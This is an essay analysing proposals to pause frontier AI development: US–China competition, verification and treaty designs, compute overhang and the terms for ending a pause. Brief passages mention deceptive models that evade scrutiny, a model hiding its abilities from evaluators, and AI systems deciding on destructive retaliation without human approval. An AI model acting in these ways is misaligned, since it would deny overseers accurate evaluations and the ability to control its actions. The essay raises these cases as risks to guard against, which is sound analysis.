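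That argument is sound for one company considered alone, but every company can make it. A single careless developer could then release all the others from their promises. A law that relies on companies' own policies should at least require a regulator to agree that the condition has been met before a company relaxes a safeguard.

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The mechanism is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, such as admitting outside evaluators, which a White House accord has since recommended to the industry.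 It is less plausible for a slowdown, because a rival gains ground by not slowing down.

Companies could instead agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In September Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

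A company may still slow down on its own without breaking antitrust law, and companies can probably share safety standards more easily than they can agree on a speed of development. Congress could remove the legal doubt about joint slowdowns by requiring every company to slow down, or by exempting a particular agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they join certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Nobody knows whether the government could extend that defence to an agreement to slow AI development.

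### All American companies

A national law ends the race between American companies but not the one with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out what must be true for both estimates to hold.

The four-to-eight-month figure is a raw lead, meaning how long ago American companies were where Chinese companies are now. If the leader halted, a rival that did all its own research would catch up in about that many months. A rival that had been relying on the leader would take longer, because it would have nothing new to learn from.

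ChinaTalk calls Chinese AI companies' reliance on American ones "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind another rider. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. They can also adopt efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work, and buy the same training tasks later for less money. Spies can steal methods or model weights, and other ideas spread through blog posts and at parties.

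Much of the debate is about distillation, although ChinaTalk stresses that it is only one of these channels. The US government accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, which China denies. In a policy paper summarised by The Decoder, Anthropic also blames smuggled chips and Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres.

Gan writes the rival's speed as

speed = a + δG

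where a is the progress it makes through its own research, G is the gap to the leader, and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the rival catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. For a six-month lead to last twelve months, learning from the leader must account for about 80% of the rival's progress before the halt. The rival then closes roughly four months of the gap in the first six months. The other two take six months more, because little remains to copy. With a four-month lead the share would have to be 94%, and with an eight-month lead 58%.

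Gan inferred these shares from the project's estimate of a year, so they cannot confirm that estimate. ChinaTalk's figures give some separate support. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. These figures describe a lasting gap rather than the time needed to catch up, but they also imply that China gains a great deal by following.

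ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute or methods would shrink the American lead substantially but not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public might not shrink it at all. If learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. Such a delay would not slow frontier research, since American companies would keep building models.

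### How large the lead is now

Recent measurements mostly fall within the AI Futures Project's range. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. In data that run to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a gap of four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

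The lead may not stay that large. The Associated Press quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Test scores are also an imperfect guide, because they leave out models that American companies have built but not released, and developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests. A drafter should therefore check the result for a lead of only three months. With the same rates of learning and research, Gan's formula gives a halted leader about eight months instead of twelve.

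The gap between the United States and China is much larger in hardware than in models. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. This helps explain why a Chinese company might advance slowly if it had no more advanced models to follow. It also means that American companies could give up a great deal of compute and still have more than their Chinese rivals.

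A slowdown can last longer than a halt. In Gan's model, the leader keeps its lead indefinitely if it progresses at least as fast as the rival could through its own research, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. Because extra research compute brings diminishing returns, this takes less than 1% of the leader's chips, compared with the 50% it devotes to capabilities research at full speed. The AI Futures Project's proposed 5% research share would be enough. If the share is 0.5% and a quarter of compute goes to safety, the rival overtakes the leader after about 20 months. Any slowdown still narrows the gap, leaving less time for a complete stop later.

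Better security would make the lead last longer. If American companies halved the rate at which the rival learns from them, Gan's estimate of the rival's catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter instead would raise it to 13.5. Westover thinks governments could steal algorithms from AI companies today, so a pause without better security may gain less time than intended.

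### Whether the work would move abroad

Critics of a national pause argue that researchers and investment would move to countries with laxer rules, which would speed up a rival just as the leading country stopped. They add that if chip factories keep running during the pause, progress can recover quickly afterwards wherever the chips end up.

Data centres are hard to move, and the US government can restrict who rents them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Researchers can move more easily. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing number now stay there. Noah Smith warns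 in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* that the Trump administration could waste America's lead by pushing Chinese researchers out.

A pause in the United States is unlikely to drive AI work abroad quickly, because few other places are ready to take it. The United States is already one of the most permissive countries for AI, and no other country has comparable numbers of chips, engineers and customers. Still, a few dozen people who know a leading company's methods could help a rival more than a few thousand ordinary engineers. Paying capabilities researchers to do safety work during the pause would give them a reason to stay, which closing their laboratories alone would not.

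### When a national slowdown raises the risk for everyone

A country that slows down can make its own models safer but increase the total danger, because a rival's models may catch up during the most hazardous period. Gan tested this with the 18-month takeoff scenario he used to compare domestic rules. He assumed that the rival does half as much safety work and that all danger ends when either country completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner can then defend everyone. Under these assumptions, if both countries race, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 80%.

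If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and moves its researchers to safety, the global risk falls to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. Pausing alone reduces the risk nearly as much because the rival spends most of that time catching up, while its models are still fairly harmless.

The monthly risk ceiling and the long waiting period lower the leader's own risk, but if a rival is racing, they raise the global risk from 80% to 97% and 87% respectively. Both rules slow the leader mainly at the end of the takeoff, so two highly dangerous programmes run side by side. Reserving 5% of compute for capabilities research and 25% for safety spreads the delay more evenly and brings the global risk down to 41%.

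A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk if one country's success is assumed to end the danger, but a 79% risk if each country stays dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff. Anyone who relies on a national pause should therefore explain how the leading country would protect itself and everyone else from a rival's later, less careful models.

### What the main parties want

President Trump opposes restrictions because he thinks China would benefit. MeriTalk reports that in September he called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" and said the government already had enough authority over AI companies. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, says the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

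Sacks is right that a lead of that size leaves little room for a long pause. But his figure does not show that a one-month pause would shorten the lead by a month. The lead would shrink by less if Chinese companies owe much of their speed to American progress.

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, objected that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. His reply doesn't settle whether China would slow down on equal terms. China's leaders also worry about AI, though some of their worries are about keeping power. According to the Associated Press, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article of AI-assisted cyberattacks and of threats to China's political and ideological security.

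Representative Casar wants an immediate American pause and a verifiable treaty with China. He compares the race to driving toward a cliff, where the winner goes over first. He argues that a pause would show China that the United States is serious, and would also slow Chinese companies because they train on American models. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles much technology law, said that expecting China to follow an American example was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous."

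Casar and Guthrie are partly talking about different effects. Guthrie's objection counts against the claim about signalling, for which there is no direct evidence yet. It does not affect the claim about training, because China would lose access to new American models whatever its government thought of the pause.

Amodei wants democratic countries to slow down first, by no more than their lead allows, and to seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls on chips. He rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks are needed, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly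 as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

His argument follows from how much safety research he thinks remains. The United States might manage alone if one more year would be enough, but no plausible lead would be long enough if the research takes ten. Trying to slow China down, though, could damage trust that a later agreement would need. Westover is blunter than Lifland about this fallback, calling it sabotage.

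Noah Smith thinks China is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that anyone in Washington would recognise when the lead was comfortable. When Qian asked people there how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating speed. A politician who makes a pause conditional on a larger lead should say how large it must be and who will measure it.

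### MIRI's draft treaty

The most restrictive detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and that a pact between the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They want a halt that could last decades, so nearly every country would have to join. The United States and China would lead an executive council and use trade, security guarantees and sanctions to bring in other countries.

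The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the upper limit, and frontier models now take hundreds of times that limit. People could keep using existing models, and the draft protects specialised work such as self-driving cars.

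Checking compliance begins with finding the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have constant physical access to those sites until engineers had built tamper-resistant devices that could show whether a chip was training a model or running one.

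The 16-chip limit fits the training limit fairly well. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a hidden group of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. That protection weakens if algorithms improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and the same 16 chips could finish the training run in three weeks.

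The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, which is its most controversial part. Perhaps a few thousand to tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on secret projects. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned work. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because algorithms could keep improving even if compute stopped growing.

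If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft compares this to past interventions against nuclear programmes and other weapons. The power to intervene would give the treaty real force, but it could also turn a dispute over a data centre into a military crisis.

The proposal is out of date in one important respect. It called for stopping before anyone trained AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because such a system is dangerous even if nobody trains another. It said that controlling how people use existing models would take more invasive measures than it included. AI has since taken over a large share of the coding at leading companies, so a treaty signed now would need rules about running models as well as training them.

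Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would also give up America's lead, expose company and state secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could hold unprecedented power. Their plan keeps more of AI's benefits than Krueger's plan to dismantle the chip industry, but it leaves a country that breaks the agreement with the chips to move quickly.

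### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a less restrictive plan as a story about how the world could go well. In this scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race. They keep developing AI under joint rules, pause in 2035 at roughly the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Their decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

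In line with Bostrom's reasoning, this pause comes much later than MIRI's so that alignment researchers can study very capable systems and get help from them. Its designers accept the danger of building those systems first.

The agreement works only if each country can detect cheating without trusting the other. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would happen only in audited clusters, and each country's research would be open to the other. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of chips. Building the tools would take one to two years, and the plan assumes it would take about ten years before someone could assemble dangerous amounts of untracked compute.

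The world's AI computing power has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, if 98.5% of it is tracked, the untracked 1.5% equals all the computing power the world had a little over two and a half years earlier. Those chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and a secret project would have to gather, power and hide them. Even so, the untracked share matters more than its small size suggests, particularly if algorithms have improved in the meantime.

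Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that no such system can be "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust the other side not to spy through inspections. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken a rule, but it cannot give the country a reason to keep obeying when its leaders or its relative power change. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

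Other critics called the tracking a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that technology people are mistaking ordinary regulation for dictatorship. Registering specialised data-centre chips is far less intrusive than watching everyone's laptop. Given MIRI's point about algorithms, however, the critics could turn out to be right if research never stopped, since ordinary computers might become powerful enough to matter.

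Researchers who study verification are more hopeful about checking large data centres than weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that some agreements are workable, but that governments would strongly resist detailed checks on AI in mobile military devices. Harack thinks investing in research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. A treaty on training therefore has better prospects than one that also tries to inspect every military use.

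### Why an agreement gets harder to police

Gan's paper identifies a problem for any long pause between rivals. If two countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, the visible gap between their models does not change. But a country that secretly restarts after two years has 16 times the computing power it had at the start, so it can close the gap sooner.

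In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, while one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months. To stay ahead, the leader must discover the cheating and restart within that time.

He then asks how much inspection would keep both countries honest. He gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other finds out too late. A cheat that is caught in time ends up in the race, with 1.0. The chance of catching it must therefore be at least

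(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

for honesty to pay. As the time for catching a cheat shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is what it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Months for the follower to catch up if it cheats | Cost of enough inspection | Worth paying? |
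|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. If a response takes two months to carry out, cooperation stops being worthwhile earlier, at month 10.9.

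The payoffs are invented, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. When Gan used the much higher risks from his own takeoff scenario, the agreement worked only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At the start, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than join one, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. The threat becomes believable only after some months of safety research.

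The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a country loses something decisive when its rival overtakes its paused models. If only the first to complete the takeoff gains a decisive advantage, the follower has less reason to cheat, because in his example the leader still finishes first after waiting the full 36 months. A 32% chance of detection also makes cheating unprofitable only on average. A government that feared one successful breakout more than it valued the agreement would want a much higher chance of detection, which it would have to pay for.

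The direction of the effect is more certain than the dates. The effect occurs because chips accumulate while models stay the same, and faster growth in compute makes it worse. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. An agreement for a long pause should therefore limit the production of new chips as well as their use. Plan A's five-year pause needs either such a limit or inspection that becomes steadily cheaper.

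In the model, a large American lead can make a deal harder as well as easier, which complicates Smith's hope that it would help. A larger lead in time helps because it leaves longer to respond to cheating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and inspectors would have to work about 2.7 times as hard. But if the leader also expects to gain more from an open race, the follower gets less out of cooperating. Raising the leader's expected share of control from 50% to 55% makes cooperation end at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. A country that wants a treaty therefore needs a large enough lead to respond to cheating, but must still offer its rival terms worth keeping.

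### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down. Before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had explained which incidents would be serious enough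 to report. It is unclear whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify.

HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. China's official news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

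Trump's language had softened by then. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told a reporter that both countries wanted "moderate regulations", though none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In the same week, Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead and that American frontier laboratories were the best defence against Chinese models.

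These agreements give officials from both countries a place to discuss the practical problems of a pause before either country is ready to accept one, though they do not limit training runs or allow data centre inspections. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The two governments could begin with a small trial, such as letting inspectors from both sides count the chips in one data centre in each country.

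## Deciding when and how the pause ends

A one-year halt may delay AI by a year or by only a few months, depending on how the halt ends. In Gan's scenario of an 18-month takeoff, a company that stops for the first year keeps receiving chips, so it restarts with four times as much compute. If it puts the usual half of that compute into capabilities research, it finishes the takeoff about five months late. If the law makes it restart at its old speed, it finishes a year late.

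### A date, a condition or no end

A fixed end date is the easiest to write into law. Companies and rival countries know how long the pause will last, and nobody has to judge whether AI has become safe. But companies can spend the pause designing a large training run and start it the day the pause expires, whatever safety researchers have found by then. Extending the pause would take a new law, which opponents could block.

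If the pause lasts until a condition is met, the people who want to resume have to make the case for it. Much then depends on the condition. The Sanders–Casar bill would keep the pause in place until there is a working regulator. That is easy to check, but the models may still be as dangerous as before. Requiring a treaty lets another government decide when the pause ends. If American companies could not resume until China signed, China could negotiate slowly to give itself time to catch up. A safety standard ties the end of the pause to the danger itself, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a very capable model is safe.

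Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) proposed a more modest safety standard. Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disclosed in it that he was married to Anthropic's president. His ideal pause would be global and would cover work on general improvements in AI, new training hardware and better algorithms. The pause would end when it was clear how to make some further progress with negligible catastrophic risk, and start again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought decades of pauses and small advances might be the right course.

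Under this condition, researchers need to determine only whether the next step is safe, and they have a better chance of doing that than of determining whether superintelligence would be safe. They could also study each new model before deciding on the one after it. But a new model can have faults its predecessor lacked, as GPT-6 Astra did. Karnofsky therefore required a science of AI good enough to detect early warning signs quickly.

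MIRI's draft treaty sets much stricter conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the next systems. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

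Some campaigners want a pause with no set length. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes waiting for a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. It also proposes resuming when "provably safe AI becomes possible". These conditions are very different, because experts might agree that a system is safe enough without a proof, and a proof may never exist.

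### Whether a temporary pause becomes permanent

During the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could become a ban. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten years under restrictions with no predictable end. A government might extend a short pause, or set safety requirements so strict that no company could meet them. He thought extension was the natural outcome, because even close examination might not expose a deceptive model and nobody had a method to prove that a model was safe.

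Barnett's main concern was that a long ban would eventually require something like a worldwide police state. As chips and algorithms improve, more people can afford to train dangerous models, so a government enforcing the ban has to watch more people. He would accept even such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence was strong enough.

He divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. His examples of the first group include the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, and the 2014 American pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

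In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. The first involved giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second involved joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other recombinant DNA work could continue. The halt lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced it with provisional safety rules and kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

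Nobody has shown that this halt prevented an accident. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, no recombinant DNA experiment had endangered public health. That may be because the rules worked or because there was little risk to reduce.

The gain-of-function pause was narrower and lasted much longer. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them resume.

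During the pause, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific analyzed the research's risks and benefits in a report of more than 1,000 pages, and a federal advisory board drew on it to recommend a review process. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted such a process. Nobody has shown that this pause reduced the risk either. Gryphon estimated the danger of the experiments, not the effect of stopping them, and the pause did not apply to privately funded or foreign laboratories. Only a handful of projects went through the new process in its first years, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding.

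Both moratoria ended, as Barnett wrote, but 38 months is a long time in AI development. At the rate METR reports, AI time horizons would double ten times in that period.

One of his examples of a moratorium that became permanent, the halt in nuclear testing, is weaker than it looks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty came after the moratorium had collapsed and still allowed underground tests. Germany supports his warning better. Its government shut the oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament then voted to abandon nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. But an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002.

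The pauses of 1974 and 2014 had a definite task, someone with the authority to end them, and researchers eager to resume. In Germany, a strong movement had opposed the technology for decades. A pause on frontier AI may well end too early because the commercial pressure to resume would be enormous. A few selected cases cannot establish how likely a pause is to become permanent, but they suggest that this is less likely when the pause has a task and a decision-maker.

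Nick Bostrom has also worried that a pause could leave AI development taboo or illegal. PauseAI replies that a pause should state its conditions for resuming development. Such conditions help only if researchers can meet them. If a law required proof of safety that researchers couldn't provide, it could produce the ban that Barnett feared.

### Why a long pause may end in a sudden jump

Factories can keep making chips during a pause on training, and companies can install them to serve customers. Researchers can also develop better training methods, though they can't use them on a large model until the pause ends. A company can then switch all this hardware to training at once and apply every improvement it has saved. The training capacity that goes unused during the pause is called a *compute overhang*.

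At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the world would have 25 times as much AI compute after a two-year pause. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the first large training run afterwards could use 225 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause. Compute might grow more slowly, because companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could use them only to serve customers.

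Without the pause, companies would have had at least the same resources by that date, but they would have built several models on the way, and people could have discovered each model's faults and adapted before the next arrived. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause removes these intermediate steps. PauseAI quotes her calculation that hardware would be at least 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty, counting only improvements in what a given sum of money buys. If the pause ended all at once, she expected capabilities to rise rapidly and fairly discontinuously, possibly with a fast takeoff.

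Karnofsky had a similar worry about a ban on large training runs that did not restrict work on hardware and algorithms. He thought progress after such a ban might be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if there had been no ban.

The largest estimates concern Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 but keep adding compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a software-driven takeoff about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would run 25 times faster and last two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same takeoff would run about 600 times faster and last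 less than a day.

These figures extend a rule of thumb very far. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the speedup is smaller: tenfold in 2033 and a hundredfold in 2040. Either way, the overhang gives each country a reason to break the agreement before the other does. In Gan's example of two rivals, that temptation grows during the pause, and doubling the length of the takeoff hardly changes how quickly a rival that cheats could catch up.

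How much the overhang matters also depends on what would happen without a pause. As Forethought points out, someone who already thinks catastrophe is 99% likely loses little if the takeoff becomes faster. Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and expects a shortage of compute to prevent a sudden takeoff, has much more to lose.

### When catching up makes a pause safer

Gan gets the opposite result for a short pause early in the takeoff. He supposes that a company pauses for twelve months at the start and that researchers learn nothing in that time. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is nearly harmless. The company then restarts with four times the compute. It moves through the early levels of capability twice as fast as it would have without the pause, and through the last and most dangerous levels in about three quarters of the usual time.

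Spending less time with dangerous models removes 0.201 of cumulative hazard, but waiting adds some back. The total falls by 0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. The reduction from spending less time with dangerous models depends little on when the pause begins, but waiting becomes more dangerous as models improve. The two effects cancel out for a twelve-month pause that starts at month 12.8, and starting it later raises the risk.

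The result holds only if later models are more dangerous than earlier ones. If the state hazard were the same at every level, waiting at an early level and hurrying through the later ones would only increase the total time the company spends in danger.

More importantly, Gan assumes that the monthly step hazard is proportional to speed. A company that advances twice as fast then faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so its total step hazard doesn't change. Hurrying therefore reduces the state hazard without increasing the total step hazard.

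If haste causes mistakes, the step hazard may rise faster than speed. If it rises with the square of speed, a company moving twice as fast faces four times the step hazard each month. With Gan's other figures unchanged, the fast restart then adds about 0.288 of step hazard. This is more than the hazard the pause removes, so the pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. The pause stops helping when doubling the speed makes the monthly step hazard a little more than three times as large.

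Belrose's warning and Gan's result are therefore compatible. Which applies depends on the still unmeasured extra danger of advancing fast.

### Making the restart less dangerous

A drafter can avoid depending on that unknown by limiting the speed of the restart. After a year in which compute quadruples, a company in Gan's scenario can repeat its original path by putting one eighth of its compute into capabilities research instead of half. If the law held it to that share, the step hazard would not rise. Even if researchers had learned nothing, the pause would add only the 0.028 from waiting, or less than one percentage point of risk. The limit would also rule out any gain from catching up quickly.

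The company can use the rest of its compute for safety research or for serving customers. Of Gan's plans, the one least burdensome to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research alone. The company then puts 21% of its compute into capabilities, 40% into safety and 39% into serving customers. At the fitted productivity, this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. It also depends on auditors or publication rules to ensure that the company actually uses the safety share for safety research.

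Governments could instead raise a capability limit in steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a version in which the United States and China raise a shared limit at the same time and rate. Developers would then build the intermediate models that a sudden restart would skip. But if chips keep accumulating, each step needs reliable enforcement, because a company that ignored the limit could move far past it.

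Halting chip production would prevent much of the overhang, and both Karnofsky and PauseAI want a pause to cover hardware. A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that a halt of more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and that voters would not support the loss of jobs and wealth. Halting production would also limit the compute available to hospitals and other ordinary users.

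Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of chip factories and data centres first, then improving AI slowly through software. Governments could allow more hardware later if software proved the more dangerous route, but it would be very hard to destroy valuable data centres once they were built. However, a large model that reasons in readable text may be safer than a smaller, more efficient one whose reasoning people cannot read. Secret projects could also steal better software more easily than acquire a data centre.

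The AI Futures Project proposes *mutually assured compute destruction* for Plan A. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. If one government caught the other cheating, it would withdraw permission and destroy the other's data centres.

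Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own in retaliation, and the Americans might already have copied out their best model. To prevent a quick recovery, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A few days of hesitation could be too long. Forethought suggests that AI systems could make the decision without human approval, but a false alarm might then wreck both economies.

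The AI Futures Project considers this threat less important for a pause within one country. A government can inspect its own companies and order them to restart slowly, so it can use the less demanding remedies.

### What the law should say about the ending

The law that imposes a pause should specify what evidence would allow a particular next step. For example, it could allow one training run with three times the effective compute of the current best model if independent evaluators had found no serious sabotage by that model in a set of tests and hired attackers had failed to steal it. Evaluators would then study the new model before anyone trained another. The law should also list findings that would stop development again, such as evidence that a model hid its abilities from evaluators.

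Nobody knows whether passing those tests would make the risk negligible. A legislature that wanted greater certainty could require the years of successful alignment work that MIRI calls for, but it should admit that this probably means a very long pause.

The law must also say who decides. A critic of *AI 2040* pointed out that the plan explains in detail how the United States and China could destroy each other's compute, but gives no procedure for deciding what to permit. In one episode, the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. One of the plan's designers replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better arrangement, and still thought the plan a significant improvement on the present. That defence is reasonable for a scenario, but a government signing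 such an agreement would want to know how it could end the pause without a crisis.

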